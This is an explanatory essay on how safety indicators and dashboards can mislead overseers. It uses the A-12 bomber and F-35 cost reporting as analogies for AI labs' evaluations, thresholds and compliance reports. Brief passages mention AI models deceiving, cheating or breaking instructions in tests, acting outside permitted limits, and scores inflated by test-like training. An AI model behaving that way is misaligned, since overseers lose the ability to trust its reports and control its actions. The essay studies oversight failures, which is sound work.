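# How safety dashboards can give AI labs and regulators an illusion of control

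## What indicators measure and how they can mislead

An indicator is a number or rating that stands in for something people cannot observe directly, such as the health of a shipbuilding project or the risk that an AI model poses. A dashboard is a set of indicators on one page or screen, often colored green, yellow or red, for readers who do not see the work itself. The US Department of Defense has overseen its large weapons projects partly through such reports since 1967. AI companies, and the regulators who have begun to supervise them, now rely on their own indicators, such as test scores, capability levels, incident counts and compliance reports.

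Officials and regulators have good reason to rely on indicators, because they can't check everything themselves. A large defense project can contain more than 100,000 separately budgeted pieces of work (Christensen, 1999, *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*), and no official in Washington can inspect them all. A regulator who wants to know what a new AI model might help a stranger do has, if anything, a harder job, because nobody can list every situation the model will meet. So someone closer to the work summarizes it in a few figures, and the reader has to trust that the figures change when the work does.

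A safety dashboard creates an illusion of control when people trust it more than the evidence warrants. Their confidence grows with the amount of reporting, even though they know no more about the risk. An official who receives forty pages a month instead of four will probably feel better informed, but the extra pages add information only if they would have looked different had the project been in trouble.

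In *Disruptive By Design*, a column for the defense-electronics association AFCEA, Lu describes "metrics theater". In Lu's example, every box on the slide is green and the senior leaders nod, but two months later the program misses a key delivery, even though nothing in the data was false. Lu names no program, so this is a practitioner's complaint and weak evidence, but it describes a failure that better data would not have prevented.

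### Earned value in one small example

Defense projects report progress mainly through a method called earned value. Suppose a project with a total budget of $100 million was due to finish $50 million worth of work by today. It has finished $40 million worth and spent $50 million.

A manager who looked only at spending would see nothing wrong, because the team planned to spend 50 by now and spent 50. The Congressional Research Service's *Earned Value Management (EVM) as an Oversight Tool for Major Capital Investments* (2007) makes the same point with an invented project that looks 9 percent under budget because it has spent $91 against a planned $100. But the contractor has finished only $65 worth of the planned work, so the project is 35 percent behind schedule and the finished work has cost 40 percent more than planned.

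Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work completed so far, which is 40 in the small example. The cost performance index (CPI) is earned value divided by actual cost, or 40/50 = 0.8, so each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work. The schedule performance index (SPI) is earned value divided by the value of the work planned to date, which is also 40/50 = 0.8. A CPI below 1 means the completed work has cost more than budgeted, and an SPI below 1 means the project is behind schedule.

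The estimate at completion (EAC) is the forecast of a project's final cost. The usual formula divides the budget for the remaining work by the cost performance index (CPI), which measures past efficiency, and adds the money already spent. If a project has spent 50, has 60 of budgeted work left and has a CPI of 0.8, its EAC is 50 + 60/0.8 = 125, a forecast overrun of 25.

Even 125 is probably too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Project Future Performance* that once a program is 20 percent complete, its cumulative CPI rarely changes by more than a tenth, and usually for the worse when it does. GAO therefore treats the CPI-based forecast as a best case. For a worst case, analysts multiply the two indexes together, on the theory that catching up on the schedule will also cost money. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and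 an EAC of about 144.

Suppose the contractor nevertheless insists that the project will finish on its original budget of 100. The team has 50 left to spend on 60 worth of work, so each remaining dollar must buy $1.20 worth of work, while each dollar spent so far has bought 80 cents' worth. GAO's *Analyze Performance* offers a rule of thumb that a forecast is too optimistic if the required efficiency exceeds the CPI by more than five percentage points. Here the gap is 40 points, so the contractor's forecast fails the test.

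Both indexes depend on the figure of 40, which somebody has to decide, and that is difficult when work is half-finished. A team that has drafted a design but not tested it might claim most of the credit or very little, and both indexes rise or fall with that claim. GAO warns that errors in the reporting system can produce good-looking indexes as easily as good work can. The indexes also don't identify causes. A CPI of 0.8 could result from expensive steel, a bad plan, or a technology that does not work, and those call for very different responses.

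### What AI companies and regulators count

AI safety has no single measure like earned value. It has a handful of indicators that people read side by side.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The company that built the model runs most of them, sometimes with help from outside evaluators or government institutes. It reports the results and its judgment of the model's safety in a document called a system card. Executives read the results before deciding whether to release the model, while regulators, customers and journalists mostly read them after its release.

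The company's own testers also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and how often it deceives, cheats or breaks its instructions in test conversations. The product and safety teams read the results first, then anyone who opens the system card.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards. The company sets its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that links them to safeguards and release decisions, and its staff judge whether a model has crossed one. Boards and regulators tend to see the verdict and a summary of the reasoning.

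Incident counts cover harm and near misses, such as misuse by customers or a model acting outside its permitted limits. Companies compile them from their own monitoring, and journalists and outside researchers add cases the companies missed or did not publish. Regulators and the public treat the counts as a sign of how safe AI systems are, but a low count can mean either that few incidents occurred or that few people looked for them.

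In a compliance report, a company's legal and policy staff state that the company has done what the law or its own framework requires. The report goes to regulators, and to directors and investors who want to know about legal exposure. It can describe the procedures accurately and still leave readers with little idea of what the model might do.

For almost every indicator on this list, the main producer is the company whose product is being evaluated. This does not make the figures false, but it means readers need to know how each could go wrong.

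### Four ways an indicator can fail

An indicator can measure the wrong thing, people can game it or optimize for it, and its threshold or baseline can move. Even when an indicator is right, the people in charge can ignore it. These problems need different fixes. An independent tester may stop gaming, for example, but won't help if a manager already has the right number and chooses to use a different one.

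#### It measures the wrong thing

The schedule performance index (SPI), which divides earned value by planned value, can mislead late in a project. When a project ends, the team has by definition completed all the planned work, so earned value equals planned value and even a ship delivered five years late finishes with an SPI of 1.0. GAO therefore gives the index much less weight late in a program than early on. A project's total may also look healthy when one part is under budget and another is failing, so GAO wants forecasts for the parts as well as the whole.

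In AI testing, the gap between an indicator and what it is meant to measure is usually wider. A capability evaluation records what testers got a model to do with the prompts, tools and time they had. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that a more patient user could get it to do so. Refusal rates also depend on which requests the testers thought to try.

#### People game it or optimize for it

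Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country picked the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

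The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of audits in British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces this restatement to earlier work by Keith Hoskin. The universities are a closer parallel to AI companies than the central banks are. Strathern observed that auditors examined a university's provision for educating students more than the education itself. In roughly the same way, a compliance report describes a company's provisions for safety more than the safety of its model.

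Goodhart also argued, though the slogan leaves this out, that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may therefore change their own behavior, or go easy on a regulated firm they can see is manipulating the outcome. On this view, a regulator may have its own reasons to want a dashboard to show that targets are being met.

Gaming can be quite mild. The Congressional Research Service quotes a management writer who thinks that when a project runs well ahead of schedule and under budget, the most likely explanation is that the manager padded the estimates. The cost and schedule indexes are then above 1 from the first month and give very little information about the work. Figures can also be flattering without anyone acting in bad faith. GAO studied 17 months of contractor data on the James Webb Space Telescope and found that both contractors, Northrop Grumman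 and Harris, were forecasting final costs below the low end of GAO's range. It also found entries for negative amounts of work and costs with no work attached. The contractors could explain the anomalies when GAO asked, but they had not always documented the explanations, and NASA had no explanations.

Developers can literally optimize an AI model for a test. Training the model on material that resembles the test will raise its score, even if the underlying behavior hasn't changed and no one meant to cheat.

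Still, the slogan overstates the law. Contractors have known for decades that the government watches their cost performance index, and the index still predicts final costs fairly well. One likely reason is that the ratio's denominator is money spent, which auditors can check against the books.

#### Its threshold or baseline moves

Rebaselining a project means replacing the plan against which managers measure its performance. This can be legitimate, since a plan that nobody can meet is useless for running the work. But GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that each new baseline also reset the measurement of cost growth to zero. The Pentagon's 2003 report to Congress showed the unit cost of the F/A-22 fighter falling by 0.33 percent. That figure was accurate, but it covered only the four months since the latest rebaselining. The report omitted the 72 percent increase over the previous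 143 months. By April 2004 the program had been rebaselined 14 times.

The fighter was an extreme case of a common practice. Of the 81 programs in the 2003 report, 49 had changed baselines more than once. The Marine Corps' H-1 helicopter upgrade showed a 1 percent drop in unit cost over 20 months, but the cost had doubled over 87 months. The law then required the Pentagon to certify a program to Congress once its unit cost grew 25 percent above the latest approved baseline, so a new baseline also changed the cost that triggered certification.

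A company's safety framework can shift in the same way. If the company redefines a threshold, a model that would have crossed the old one may fall well below the new one.

Gaming and rebaselining can look identical on a dashboard, and both can look like success. The table shows the small project again, and the project itself is the same in all three columns. In the middle column, the team has claimed a credit of 10 for work it has not finished. In the right-hand column, managers have approved a new budget of 125, with 50 for the finished work, which is what it cost, and 75 for the rest.

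| | Accurate report | Too much credit | New baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Work planned to date | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Earned value | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Actual cost | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CPI | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SPI | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPI-based EAC | 125 | 100 | 125 |
| Forecast overrun | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The new baseline at least has the final cost right. What has gone is any sign that the cost used to be 100.

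#### It is right, and people ignore it

The Pentagon had good evidence by the early 1990s that projects do not recover from cost overruns. In *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, Christensen compared the overruns on 64 completed contracts at successive stages of completion with the final overruns. The final overrun was larger on average, and the difference was statistically significant between the 10 and 70 percent marks. The results were similar for development and production contracts, for aircraft and ships, and for fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. Christensen chose the sample by judgment, not at random, and left out canceled contracts, but Pentagon analysts had reached the same conclusion from more than 500 contracts.

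Contractors kept forecasting recoveries anyway. GAO's cost guide describes an airborne laser program that had already overrun by almost $300 million while the contractor predicted no overrun at completion. GAO forecast an overrun of between $400 million and nearly $1 billion. Christensen's 1999 article cites a RAND study which found that estimates at completion had been systematically too low for more than 20 years. The same pattern appeared in the Navy's A-12 bomber program, whose managers had accurate cost data but did not use them.

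Such cases suggest that better measurement alone may not fix oversight. Lu proposes deciding in advance, for each indicator, how managers will respond if the trend passes a certain point. Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are an attempt to do this. Whether they work depends on whether the company carries out the planned response even when it is expensive.

### Why weapons programs are a useful comparison

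GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, puts the average time to get a new weapon system to service members at 12 years, so for most of a program's life its funders have reports but no weapon. Weapons programs are also technically uncertain. Bennet (2026), in *GAO Report*, summarizes GAO's latest annual assessment of the Pentagon's programs under a headline that attributes late deliveries to immature technologies. Because a plan for something nobody has built before is partly a guess, any indicator that measures progress against the plan is partly a guess too.

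The people who report indicators may also have a stake in the results. The program office passes summaries of contractors' cost data to the Secretary of Defense's staff and to Congress, where, Christensen notes, they may affect whether the program keeps its funding. The program office naturally advocates for the program, and its cost forecasts, though usually higher than the contractor's, may still be too optimistic. GAO says that choosing a forecast is hard because people believe bad news could jeopardize a program and its managers. That belief may be exaggerated, since large overruns have rarely led to cancellation, but it can still influence reports. An AI company is in a similar position when its own staff run the tests that a finished model must pass before the company can release it and earn revenue from it.

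Defense is also a useful case because its failures are on the public record. The F-35 fighter program was rated green in December 2009 while it was in trouble. Auditors and investigators have since reviewed that program and others like it, and their findings let readers compare the dashboard ratings with what people closer to the work knew at the time.

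## The A-12 bomber: accurate cost data that managers did not use

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth bomber that the US Navy planned to fly from aircraft carriers in place of its aging A-6 Intruders. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it together. Three years later the Navy terminated the contract, after spending $2.7 billion and before the companies had assembled a single aircraft. For the last year and a half of the contract, the companies' own cost reports showed that the project was in serious trouble. Several analysts read the reports correctly and told their superiors, yet in April 1990 the Secretary of Defense assured Congress that the program was on course.

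### A price ceiling and a closed program

The contract had a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The government would pay all costs up to the target. It would pay 60 percent of costs between the target and the ceiling, and the contractors would pay the other 40 percent, as GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991) explains. The contractors would also pay everything above the ceiling. They owed the Navy eight aircraft for flight tests and five full-scale test articles for ground tests. The first flight was due in June 1990.

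The ceiling, which seemed to protect taxpayers, also made a forecast of costs above it very unwelcome. The government reimbursed 80 percent of the contractors' costs each month, but federal rules required officials to reduce those payments once the forecast final cost passed the ceiling. Both companies were under pressure to bring in cash. *How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) quotes Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who later led the official inquiry, as saying that this pressure "would create an incentive to be optimistic."

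The program was also highly classified. A small office on the Defense Secretary's staff, headed by a career official, Gary Christle, normally collected cost data on large contracts and made its own forecasts. Abba (2026) recounts in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the A-12's classification shut the office out. Abba was Christle's senior analyst and later testified for the government as an expert witness against the contractors. His account of how the warning was passed through the Pentagon is the most detailed one, but he was an insider who openly admires Christle, and he adapted the account from a paper he wrote as the events were ending.

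Secrecy kept out the independent analysts, but people inside the program already knew that costs could exceed the ceiling. In March and July 1989 a Navy cost analyst gave the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, a range of forecasts, the highest of which was $200 million above the ceiling. Beach concluded that Elberfeld also knew, directly or through the program's business manager, that the contractors' recent work was costing more than their average to date and that the forecast based on that average was the lowest the analyst could offer.

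In reports to superiors that November and the following February, Elberfeld replaced the analyst's forecast with a lower one because he believed the contractors would become more efficient. Beach accepted Elberfeld's claim that he had "repeatedly and forcefully" told superiors about major challenges. But a superior could hear that a stealth bomber was hard to build without learning that the contract was about to exceed its ceiling.

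Problems on the factory floor matched the cost data. By September 1989 the companies still lacked the production-quality assembly tools they should have had in place. Engineers were releasing drawings late, which delayed parts, and Beach thought the companies could probably no longer make the first flight scheduled for June 1990. In October the Pentagon comptroller's staff warned that the program was two years behind schedule and $500 million over the ceiling. Officials set that warning aside too. An analyst in the comptroller's office explained that "no one agreed with us."

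### From the warning to the termination

In December 1989, as the threat from the Warsaw Pact receded, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. Donald Yockey, the deputy to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, wanted cost data on all four and arranged for Christle's office to see the A-12 data on March 26, 1990. One of Christle's analysts went through it that day and reported that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the analysis and told Yockey that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. His office also estimated that the program was at least a year behind schedule.

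Christle then briefed the Navy's program manager and other acquisition officials. According to Abba, they called the presentation "compelling" but noted that Christle had only just seen the data and did not know the program in detail. On April 4 the warning reached John Betti, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition. Betti first wanted to call the chief executives of both companies, but Christle, Yockey and another official advised him to wait because the government was negotiating sensitive contract changes. He did not call until April 13. Meanwhile, on April 5, one of Betti's subordinates mentioned the billion-dollar estimate in a briefing to Cheney, but nobody there examined it closely.

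Accounts of the April 13 calls differ. Abba writes that General Dynamics conceded that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb. The Department of Defense Inspector General, drawing on Beach's inquiry, reports that the company's chief executive told Betti he still expected to finish within the ceiling, and described the smaller overrun later, to investigators. In Abba's version, then, Betti heard at least partial confirmation of Christle's warning.

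McDonnell Douglas's chief executive told Betti on a call that costs would stay within the ceiling. Government auditors later found that an estimate by the company's aircraft division, dated April 5, eight days before the call, put the final cost above the ceiling. The division had not used that estimate in its requests for payment, and the auditors referred the matter to criminal investigators as a potential irregularity. Their finding does not show what the chief executive knew at the time of the call.

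On April 17 Betti told Cheney that the A-12 had some cost risk and a tight schedule, but he named no specific problem. When Cheney testified to Congress on April 26, he cut the planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620 but projected that the first flight would take place by early 1991 and that development would finish within the ceiling (GAO, *Navy A-12 Cost and Requirements*, 1990).

Elberfeld told investigators that on May 4 the contractors acknowledged for the first time that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. According to Beach's inquiry, he also told superiors that the companies had admitted to being "at or over ceiling" on April 25, the day before Cheney testified.

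Elberfeld now wanted to warn Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly answered, "I'm not going to take a problem to [Cann] without a solution." According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Calvert had Elberfeld reduce his briefing to a two-page paper, which then shrank to one page. Calvert finally told him not to bring the paper to a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft, and Elberfeld kept quiet there.

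The Navy ordered those six aircraft on May 31 for about $1.2 billion. On June 1, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be delayed again, that the aircraft would not meet some specifications, and that development would exceed the cost ceiling by more than they could absorb.

The Navy Secretary ordered Beach's inquiry in July, and Beach reported in November. On January 5, 1991, Cheney met with senior officials to decide whether to rescue the program. He asked repeatedly how much more it would cost, but nobody could be sure. He refused to ask Congress for a bailout, and on January 7 the Navy terminated the contract for default. The companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court before the parties settled in 2014.

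### What the April 1990 figures showed

Christensen's 1999 article reproduces the cost data for April 1990, the month of Cheney's testimony. The plan called for $2,080 million of work by then. The contractors had completed $1,491 million of it and spent $1,950 million. The total budget was $4,046 million, and the contractors forecast a final cost of $4,400 million.

The cost performance index (CPI) was therefore 1,491/1,950 = 0.76, and the schedule performance index (SPI) was 1,491/2,080 = 0.72. The companies had spent 48 percent of the budget to complete 37 percent of the work.

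The budget for the remaining work was 4,046 − 1,491 = 2,555, so the CPI-based forecast of the final cost was 1,950 + 2,555/0.7646 = 5,292. The table compares the contract's ceiling of 4,777 with this forecast, the contractors' own forecast, and three others that use different measures of past efficiency.

| Basis of forecast | Efficiency assumed | Final cost ($ millions) | Compared with ceiling |
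|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own forecast | 1.04 | 4,400 | 377 below |
| CPI | 0.76 | 5,292 | 515 above |
| 80% CPI, 20% SPI | 0.76 | 5,334 | 557 above |
| SPI | 0.72 | 5,514 | 737 above |
| CPI × SPI | 0.55 | 6,612 | 1,835 above |

Christle's estimate of at least $1 billion above the ceiling implies a final cost of about $5.8 billion or more, which is within the range of $5.292 billion to $6.612 billion. Anyone could have calculated that range from the contractors' monthly report, which may be why Christle's office needed so little time.

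The 1.04 in the table's first row is the to-complete index, the efficiency a contractor must achieve on all the remaining work to meet a given forecast. It equals the budget for the remaining work divided by the money left to spend under the forecast, or 2,555/(4,400 − 1,950) = 1.04. The contractor had achieved only 0.76 so far, so its efficiency would have had to rise by more than a third at once and stay there until the end. The gap between the two figures was 28 percentage points, while the limit in GAO's rule of thumb is five.

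The contractors' forecast of the final overrun was also optimistic. By April the completed work had cost $1,950 million against a budget of $1,491 million, an overrun of $459 million, or 31 percent. They expected the whole contract to cost $4,400 million against a budget of $4,046 million, an overrun of $354 million, or 9 percent. They were therefore predicting that they would finish the remaining work for $105 million less than its budget.

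### Why a recovery was implausible

*Cost Performance Index Stability*, by Christensen and Heise, provides the best evidence against expecting a contractor to recover from a terrible start. Recovery is possible in principle, perhaps because the early work was the hardest or the workforce was still learning. The paper examined 155 defense contracts from 44 programs and defined a contract's cumulative CPI as stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then on differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable on 134 of the 155 contracts (86 percent) from the 20 percent completion point, on 141 from the 30 percent point, and on 150 from the 40 percent point.

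People often overstate this finding. *EAC Evaluation Methods* (Christensen and Templin, 2002) describes it as true of every contract from the 20 percent point, although 21 contracts were exceptions. Stability alone also doesn't rule out the A-12 forecast. A final cost of 4,400 on a budget of 4,046 implies a final CPI of 0.92, which is about 0.16 above April's 0.76 and within the 0.2 band.

The direction of movement is stronger evidence against the contractors' forecast. Christensen and Heise fitted a straight line to each contract's index, and it sloped down on 126 contracts and up on 29. The movements were also small. From the 30 percent point onward, the average gap between an index's highest and lowest values was about 0.1. The A-12's contractors were therefore forecasting an unusually large rise, when the index had trended upward on fewer than one contract in five.

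The index is stable partly because it is cumulative. Each new month counts for less as the total grows, so even a great improvement late in a project hardly moves it. Performance over shorter periods varied a good deal, and only 6 percent of the contracts had a stable three-month CPI in the second half of the work. A manager who wants to believe in a recovery can probably find a good quarter to cite. But 63 percent of the A-12's work was still ahead in April 1990, so a real improvement could still have shown in the cumulative index.

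Instead, the CPI had fallen to 0.72 by September, when 47 percent of the work was complete, according to Christensen's study of cost overruns. If the total budget had not changed, that implies the contractors had completed only about 60 cents' worth of budgeted work for each dollar spent since April.

Christensen and Heise published their results in 1993, so Betti could not have consulted them. But Pentagon analysts had long asserted the pattern, and Beach cited the department's experience with more than 400 programs since 1977. He criticized the A-12 program office for treating the CPI-based forecast as the most the aircraft might cost, when experience suggested it was about the least.

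It was much less certain how far the cost would rise above that minimum. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, a later study of 27 contract efforts, confirms that the CPI-based forecast is a minimum for most of a project's life. But in that sample, such forecasts did not settle within 10 percent of the final cost until the work was about 70 percent complete. Even the pessimistic method of multiplying the two indexes can give a forecast that is too low. Christensen's *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost* found that, on 120 contracts completed after the A-12's cancellation, this method's forecasts averaged 18 percent below the final cost when the work was 20 percent complete and 8 percent below at the halfway point.

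The A-12 seems to have been heading the same way. By the time the program was terminated, the Navy's estimate was $7.5 billion, almost $900 million above the top of April's range, while the contractors' was $5.4 billion. Another Pentagon cost group estimated development at about $10.6 billion, including the government's own expenses. The April figures were accurate enough to show that the contract would exceed its ceiling, but they understated the excess.

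### Whether the A-12 was typical

Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" that led program offices to suppress realistic estimates, and he thought it probably extended beyond the Navy to other defense programs. In *Cost overrun optimism*, Christensen (1994) tested that suspicion on 64 completed contracts by comparing the overruns at various stages with the final overruns that contractors and government officials were predicting. Both groups were too optimistic throughout the life of the contracts, in all three military services and for every type of contract he examined.

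In his companion study, Christensen found that the final overrun averaged 18 percent and ranged from 3 percent under budget to 109 percent over. Development contracts averaged 21 percent and production contracts 16 percent. The average overrun grew by about two percentage points with each additional tenth of the work completed. On that pattern, a contractor already 31 percent over budget should expect that figure to rise, but the A-12's contractors expected it to fall by more than two-thirds.

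These studies support Beach's point about optimism, though they can't show that anyone suppressed an estimate, because a forecaster can be too hopeful without hiding anything. They also suggest that the A-12 was an unusually bad project. Its CPI was 0.76, whereas Christensen and Templin found an average of 0.996 at the 20 percent point and 0.951 at the end among 147 contracts that finished before the end of 1991. Habitual optimism may do limited harm on a contract that ends up 5 or 10 percent over budget, and perhaps officials had come to tolerate it.

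### The dispute over blame

Beach's team conducted interviews under oath with everyone from the contractors to top Pentagon officials. According to Abba's summary of the findings, both companies had excellent cost and schedule systems, and the analysts saw the trends and reported them, but nobody in management relied on the reports. The Navy Secretary censured and reassigned two senior officers, including Elberfeld, and asked a third to retire early. He left Elberfeld on the list for promotion to admiral, reasoning that Elberfeld's errors of judgment were isolated and that Elberfeld's superiors had failed him.

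According to the Inspector General, Beach found that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had operated them properly. Government representatives at the plants approved payments without comparing the money spent with the physical progress. The Navy signed off on three contract items before the work was complete, and Beach said such approvals "fostered the illusion" that the program had passed its milestones.

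The A-12's earned value data showed a failing project, but an official who judged the program by its completed milestones, a less reliable indicator, would have thought it healthy. The Navy also tied payments to milestones. GAO found that the Navy paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews, including $270 million for an April 1988 review that mainly established that the contractors understood the requirements. Navy officials told GAO that one purpose of these reviews was to relieve the contractors of some of the financial burden of development.

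Investigators disagreed about Betti's actions. Beach's team judged them appropriate because he had expressed serious concern to the responsible officials and so had more reason to rely on their answers. The Inspector General concluded that Betti had erred by accepting general assurances from the Navy and the contractors without insisting that they show whether Christle's analysis contained any errors. Betti resigned in December 1990, two days after the Inspector General testified before the House Armed Services Committee.

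The Inspector General accepted Beach's description of events and all of his recommendations, but the two sides disagreed about what a senior official is obliged to do when a subordinate reports an unwelcome figure.

Betti said he discounted the estimate because Christle, though "very knowledgeable," was "a new kid on the block" where the A-12 was concerned, and because the figures did not match the existing estimates. He therefore did not raise them as a red flag with Cheney. His doubt was understandable, since the estimate was about a week old when he heard it, came from someone who knew almost nothing about the aircraft, and contradicted the Navy and two large companies that knew the program intimately.

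Still, the Inspector General has the better argument. Christle based his forecast on the contractors' own figures for work completed and money spent, so his inexperience did not matter as it would have in a dispute about composite materials or radar. Betti had three weeks before Cheney's testimony to ask the Navy what would make the remaining work a third more efficient than the work already done. The competing estimates were also less independent than they looked. The program office had been forwarding forecasts to its superiors that assumed the contractors would improve, and the contractors had a financial reason to predict that they would. An executive at an AI company could dismiss an outside evaluator as a newcomer in the same way, and it would be equally important to ask whether the disputed finding depends on long experience with the model.

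The judgment in Betti's favor also came from a team that was not fully independent of him. He had named Christle and two others from his organization to the team, and Christle drafted the report's sections on cost analysis. Christle and Abba both regarded Betti as the most effective person to have held the job, and the Inspector General's conclusion dismayed them. Abba still writes that "any failure was his" and that the staff gave him every chance to act.

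### Between the number and the decision

When Cheney terminated the program, he complained that no one could tell him what it would finally cost. Many estimates existed, but Christensen points out that the more credible ones never appeared in the contractors' cost report or in the summaries that went to Cheney's office. Cheney had attended two briefings where someone mentioned a $1 billion overrun, but his spokesman said that he kept hearing that the problem was under control.

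Congress had even less access to the data. Its main source was the Selected Acquisition Report, the Pentagon's regular summary of each major program. The report it received on April 25, 1990, described the program as of the previous December and listed a first flight in June 1990, a date that people in the program already expected to miss. The next report arrived on October 29, a day after Congress adjourned and several days after both chambers passed the defense spending bill. GAO concluded that the official reports were neither timely nor accurate.

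More precise measurement would have helped Cheney and Congress little. The decision in April 1990 depended on whether the contractors could finish within the ceiling, and every forecast based on their actual performance put the cost above it. A better index might have raised the estimate from $5.3 billion toward $7.5 billion, but Elberfeld could have replaced that figure too, and Betti could have disregarded it for the same reason.

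The truth would have come out sooner if someone without a stake in the program had been able to see the Navy analyst's forecast in July 1989 and delay the next decision until Elberfeld explained why his own was lower. July 1989 was nine months before Cheney testified and ten months before the Navy ordered six more aircraft. Elberfeld could substitute his own number without giving anyone outside the program a reason. The Pentagon later required program offices to justify any forecast below the CPI-based one.

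## The F-35 in December 2009: a green rating on a program in trouble

Managers of the A-12 replaced or ignored figures they didn't like. Two decades later, government inspectors on the F-35 fighter program calculated and reported an unfavorable figure but still rated it green.

The F-35, then usually called the Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth fighter with separate versions for the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop it in October 2001. By early 2010 the Pentagon expected to spend $323 billion on 2,457 aircraft, more than on any other weapon, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010).

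The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors' work for the Pentagon, had a team at Lockheed's plant in Fort Worth, Texas, that assessed the F-35 program every month. The December 2009 assessment, *Joint Strike Fighter* (DCMA, 2009), has a warning against release on every page. The Center for Defense Information (2010), a research group, obtained almost two years of these reports through a freedom-of-information request. The public copies omit most of the dollar figures.

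### The seven indicators

The December report rates seven indicators. "Early production aircraft" are the first small batches that Lockheed built for the military services while it was still testing the design.

| Indicator | Rule for green | Latest value | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of early production aircraft | Within 10 working days of the contract date | 83 days late | Red |
| Supplier deliveries | At least 96% on time | 72% | Red |
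| Supplier quality | Rating of at least 96% | 94.5% | Yellow |
| Cost and schedule | Forecast cost less than 5% over budget | 4.991% over | Green |
| Manufacturing defects | Below the year's goal | Withheld | Green |
| Software productivity | Withheld | Withheld | Green |
| Parts that match the design | At least 95% | 99% | Green |

The two measures rated red were well past their limits. Aircraft were about four months late on average, and DCMA did not expect suppliers to meet their delivery target until between 2011 and 2013. Some green ratings were less informative. For example, the 99 percent in the last row is the score for November, when nobody held an audit.

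The cost and schedule indicator was the broadest of the seven because it covered the whole development contract. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the report.

### How a 4.991 percent overrun became green

DCMA forecast the development contract's final cost itself and compared it with Lockheed's budget. The difference, as a percentage of the budget, is the projected cost variance, and a minus sign means an overrun. The rating was green above −5 percent, yellow between −5 and −10, and red below −10. In December 2009 the variance was −4.991 percent, so the rating was green.

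An increase of $900,000 in the forecast for every $10 billion of budget would have turned the rating yellow. No forecast of a fighter's development cost is that precise. The rating depended on whether the overrun would be 4 percent or 6, which DCMA could not have known.

Any threshold turns a trivial difference near the line into a change of color, and gives the same color to a project that is on budget and one that is 4.9 percent over. Printing the figure beside the color, as DCMA did in the body of its report, solves most of the problem for anyone who reads the body.

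The indicator's name was also misleading. "Cost and schedule" compared two amounts of money, so a delay affected the rating only to the extent that DCMA had included its cost in the forecast. A program could run years late and stay green if the forecast cost of the delay was small enough.

The neighboring months show how loosely DCMA applied the rule.

| Monthly report | Projected cost variance | Color under the 5% rule | Color DCMA gave |
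|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | −4.072% | Green | Green |
| October 2009 | −4.072% | Green | Green |
| November 2009 | −5.003% | Yellow | Green |
| December 2009 | −4.991% | Green | Green |
| January 2010 | −4.991% | Green | Green |
| February 2010 | −5.495% | Yellow | Green |
| March 2010 | −5.320% | Yellow | Yellow |

November's green rating could be justified under another version of the rule in the same reports, which divides Lockheed's budget by DCMA's forecast and counts 0.95 or above as green. An overrun of 5.003 percent gives 1/1.05003 = 0.952, which passes. But the overrun of 5.495 percent in DCMA's February 2010 report gives 0.948, which fails both versions.

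The overrun fell back under 5 percent just after crossing it, and carelessness seems a likelier explanation than manipulation. Someone determined to stay under 5 percent would hardly have printed 5.495 percent and called it green. The variance was also identical in September and October, although the cost performance index (CPI) fell from 0.969 in DCMA's September report to 0.951 in its October report, so somebody may have carried the old figure over.

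The rating finally turned yellow in DCMA's March 2010 report, even though the projected overrun had shrunk since February. By then the Secretary of Defense had replaced the head of the program.

### What DCMA wrote alongside the rating

The inspectors reported the program's problems. In September they wrote that the delivery dates for the first production aircraft were "not recoverable." In December they called Lockheed's budget and cost forecast optimistic. The forecast required the remaining work to be about nine percentage points more efficient than recent work, nearly twice the gap that GAO's rule of thumb allows. Lockheed gave assurance that a later batch would arrive on time, but DCMA observed that "these success oriented plans have been extremely challenging to execute."

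They also warned that Lockheed was projecting no remaining management reserve, the money a contractor sets aside for unforeseen problems. Flight testing and software, where such problems were most likely, were far from finished. GAO found that the reserve had shrunk from more than $1 billion in August 2008 to about $100 million in November 2009. The Pentagon had already refilled it once, in late 2007, partly by cutting two test aircraft.

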